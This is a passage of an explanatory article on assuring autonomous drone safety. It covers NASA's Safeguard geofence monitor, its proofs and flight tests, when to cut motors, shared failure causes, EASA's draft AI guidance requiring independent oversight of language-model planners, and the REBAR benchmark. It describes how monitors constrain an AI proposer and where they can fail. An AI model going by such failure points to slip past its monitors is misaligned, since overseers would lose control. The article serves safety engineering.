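| 100 m | 20 m/s | 90 m | 135 m |

At 100 metres up, the blood-delivery drone would lose power 90 metres from the zone, whereas an ordinary shield could let it fly to within 60 metres before braking. The backstop needs the extra 30 metres because it doesn't depend on working brakes, and this closes some legal routes to fast flights.

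### What NASA proved and what it flew

Safeguard checks whether the drone is inside a polygon by counting the edges that a line drawn outward from the drone crosses. As a second test, it counts how many times the polygon's boundary circles the drone. A coding error is unlikely to affect both methods in the same way.

Dill and colleagues used a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof, to show that many of the core functions are correct, including the one that determines whether the line crosses a given edge. They did not prove the whole line-drawing method correct, which they expect would involve the Jordan curve theorem. This theorem, which looks obvious but is hard to prove, states that a closed loop divides a plane into an inside and an outside.

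The proofs also assume exact numbers, but a computer rounds them. To check the effect of rounding, the team compared the code with its mathematical specification on 500 polygons with 200 points each. Wherever the two disagreed about a point, the team checked that it was very close to an edge. This is strong evidence for the code, since such a small rounding error hardly matters compared with a position error of several metres.

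NASA also developed the software to its Class B standard, which covers mission-critical software for uncrewed spaceflight. The standard requires checks similar to those for airliner software, but Class B is not the same as aviation's level B.

In *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues report flight tests with an eight-rotor drone. In one series, they disconnected Safeguard's outputs and flew the drone across a boundary many times. Safeguard produced no false alarms and missed no crossings.

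In another test, the drone flew along a street at 8 m/s towards a closed zone over an intersection. It stopped and backed away when warned, then tried again. It made three attempts, and got closer on the later ones because it was flying more slowly. The team then simulated a failed autopilot that did not respond to the warning. Safeguard sent the terminate signal, and the drone landed before it reached the zone.

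That signal triggered a landing rather than a power cut, because the team wanted to keep its aircraft. The flight therefore tested the detection and the signal, but not how far a falling drone travels, which determines the size of the buffer. Young and colleagues list this distance as unfinished work, especially in wind. The options they were exploring included assuming stronger winds than forecast and forbidding take-off above a set wind speed.

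Flight tests are also a slow way to rule out rare failures. EASA (2025) sets a target for drone operations of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. An operator would need about 3 million flight hours without a death to show this with 95% confidence from flight tests alone. A fleet of 1,000 drones flying eight hours a day would take just over a year, and the operator might have to start over after a major design change.

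Proofs, simulations and monitors can reduce the flying required, but engineers have no agreed way to calculate by how much. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) describe this difficulty in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies* and propose the concept of "assurance efficacy" to address it.

### When to cut the motors

Cutting power is safer than continuing only if the falling drone is less likely to hurt someone than the runaway drone would be.

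| Below the drone | Ahead of the drone | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | Airport approach path | Cut power |
| Busy street | Empty reserve, closed to protect birds | Keep flying |
| Busy street | Packed stadium | Depends on the numbers at risk and on whether the drone has a parachute |

Dill and colleagues consider a simple power cut suitable where a crash is acceptable, such as over an uninhabited field. Near people, they suggest stopping the motors and releasing a parachute. A parachute softens the impact but lets the wind carry the drone. A drone descending at 5 m/s from 100 metres is in the air for 20 seconds, and a 10 m/s wind moves it 200 metres in that time. The terminate boundary would then have to be at least 200 metres from the zone instead of 90.

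The operator chooses the termination method before the flight, and Safeguard doesn't check whether anyone is below when it sends the termination signal. The safety of people on the ground therefore depends on where the operator lets the drone fly. The German Aerospace Center's ALAADy project, which Nagarajan and colleagues describe, plans cargo flights over unpopulated land. If the aircraft breaches its geofence, the system ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area.

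Around a closed zone in a city, the same logic can endanger people nearby, because the drone falls in the buffer outside the zone. A geofence that protects a refinery, for example, could make a drone fall on the houses next door. The designer should account for those houses when setting the route, and may need to keep drones out of the buffer altogether.

False alarms matter much more when the shield cuts the motors than when it issues an ordinary veto. Braking needlessly once per flight is a nuisance, but cutting the motors that often would make the shield unusable. Suppose a power cut over a district kills someone 1% of the time. To meet EASA's target, the drones there could lose power at most once in 10,000 flight hours, even if nothing else ever caused a death. Over farmland, where the chance might be 0.01%, the limit would be once in 100 hours.

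### Failures that the shield and the proposer share

Suppose the proposer makes a dangerous error on one flight in 1,000, and the shield fails on one flight in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both happen on the same flight once in a million flights. If one in ten of each system's failures comes from a shared cause, such as a jammed signal, both happen on the same flight about once in 10,000 flights. Eliminating the shield's other failures would then barely lower that rate.

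Separate hardware removes only some of these causes. Safeguard has its own receiver, but it uses signals from the same satellites as the drone's, so a tall building or a jammer can disrupt both at once. The ground transmitters address this by providing a second position source, which Dill and colleagues treat as optional, depending on how much assurance the mission needs. A designer who wants independence in a city should treat it as essential.

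An outdated map is harder to deal with. Safeguard's two methods for checking a polygon will both give the wrong answer if the polygon is wrong. The team followed aviation data standards, which cover accuracy, completeness, timeliness and a record of every change. These make it unlikely that a boundary is corrupted on its way to the aircraft. They don't protect against a zone closing after take-off, because Safeguard loads its boundaries before the flight.

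Giving the planner and the shield maps from different suppliers helps only if the suppliers don't copy the same record. A live feed of closures would deal with changes during the flight if the shield treats a lost feed as a fault.

Developers can also be a shared cause of failure. People outside the development team should therefore test a shield too, particularly since DroneServer's own trials exposed defects in its safety layer.

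### EASA's draft guidance on AI

European guidance is moving towards the same arrangement. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment until 12 August. It extends earlier guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", in which a person may be absent during the operation. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still called it a proposal, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

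According to Ramos Silva and Burke's summary, the draft describes an oversight system for the highest level of automation. The system monitors the AI, constrains or overrides it, and alerts the operator, and it has to be independent of the AI in both function and technology. A geofence in ordinary code could meet the independence requirement, but a second language model that reviewed the first one's plans presumably would not. DroneServer's checks constrain the model but don't alert anyone.

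The draft treats a large general-purpose language model as an off-the-shelf component, because its user can't control how the developer built it. It would allow such a model only up to level D, the lowest level with any requirements, and only where the model's errors could reduce safety no more than slightly. Dill and colleagues report that studies of drone operations classed a failed geofence as potentially catastrophic. A language model could therefore propose the blood-delivery route, but it could not be relied on to keep the drone out of the closed zone.

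This guidance isn't binding, and no published aviation standard yet covers how to assure AI itself. According to Ramos Silva and Burke, the first one, ED-324/ARP6983, was still a draft in November 2026. Its first issue covers only supervised learning in systems that don't change in service, which excludes language models and reinforcement learning policies. An assured monitor currently looks like the most practical route to approval for drones that use these models to propose actions.

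### Scoring ethical behaviour

A benchmark might be a simpler way to show that a drone behaves acceptably. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) starts from five principles, which say that an AI system must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It breaks these down into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviours, then 135 observables that software can measure in a simulation. One observable is whether the drone recognises a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it.

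Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100 that depends on the conditions. The easiest condition sets the figure, so if the rain rates 20 and the fog rates 30, the difficulty is 20. For each run, the software takes the lowest difficulty among the observables that the drone passed as the score, and the share that it passed as the confidence. The paper's worked example has three observables:

| Run | Observable 1 (difficulty 30) | Observable 2 (difficulty 80) | Observable 3 (difficulty 50) | Score | Confidence |
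|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100% |
| 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

The drone did worse in run 2 but got a higher score, because a failed observable drops out of the calculation. Only the confidence fell. Diller and colleagues chose this method to track successes and failures separately, so a reader needs both the score and the confidence.

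Diller and colleagues tested a simulated quadrotor in 215 configurations as it searched for military targets, such as a mobile radar. It recognised objects well and usually completed its mission. But its confidence was low for one attribute, not marking targets near bystanders, even in configurations rated low in difficulty. They conclude that the drone should not operate where bystanders are likely.

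The finding is useful and the conclusion is sensible. However, a configuration counts as easy if any one of its conditions is easy, so some of these failures may have happened in scenes that were hard in other ways.

The combined score can't support a claim about a hard constraint, because averaging lets good results elsewhere make up for a violation. A hard constraint is meant to prevent that. If observable 1 were a ban on marking targets near bystanders, the drone would have broken it in half its runs and still averaged 83% confidence. With 135 observables weighted equally, a drone that broke one rule on every run and passed everything else would score 99%.

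The same simulations could provide better evidence if the researchers reported violations of each hard constraint separately, along with the number of runs that tested it. Even 215 runs without a violation would be compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4%. It would take about 300,000 runs without a violation to show that the rate is below one in 100,000, and the result would still apply only to the simulated aircraft. Diller and colleagues also note that simulation can't measure the reliability of a physical kill switch, and Safeguard's terminate line depends on one.

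### Opening the rules to scrutiny

No proof, flight test or score can establish that the rules are right. Experts can choose 135 observables and set a pass mark for each, but people under the flight path may care about something that isn't on the list. EASA's AI framework includes public confidence among its themes, alongside technical assurance and human oversight.

Scrutiny is useful only if people can see the actual rules. The blood-delivery company could publish its definition of a crowd, its ranking of the rules, and a map of where its drones would come down after a power cut. A hospital might object that a boundary delays urgent deliveries, and a school might point out that its playing field is full when the company assumes it is empty.

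Public comments are weaker evidence of consent. Many people affected will never hear about the consultation, and some who do won't understand what a 90-metre buffer means for their street. The company would have to ask the households in the buffer directly, and ask again whenever it moved the boundary or flew higher.
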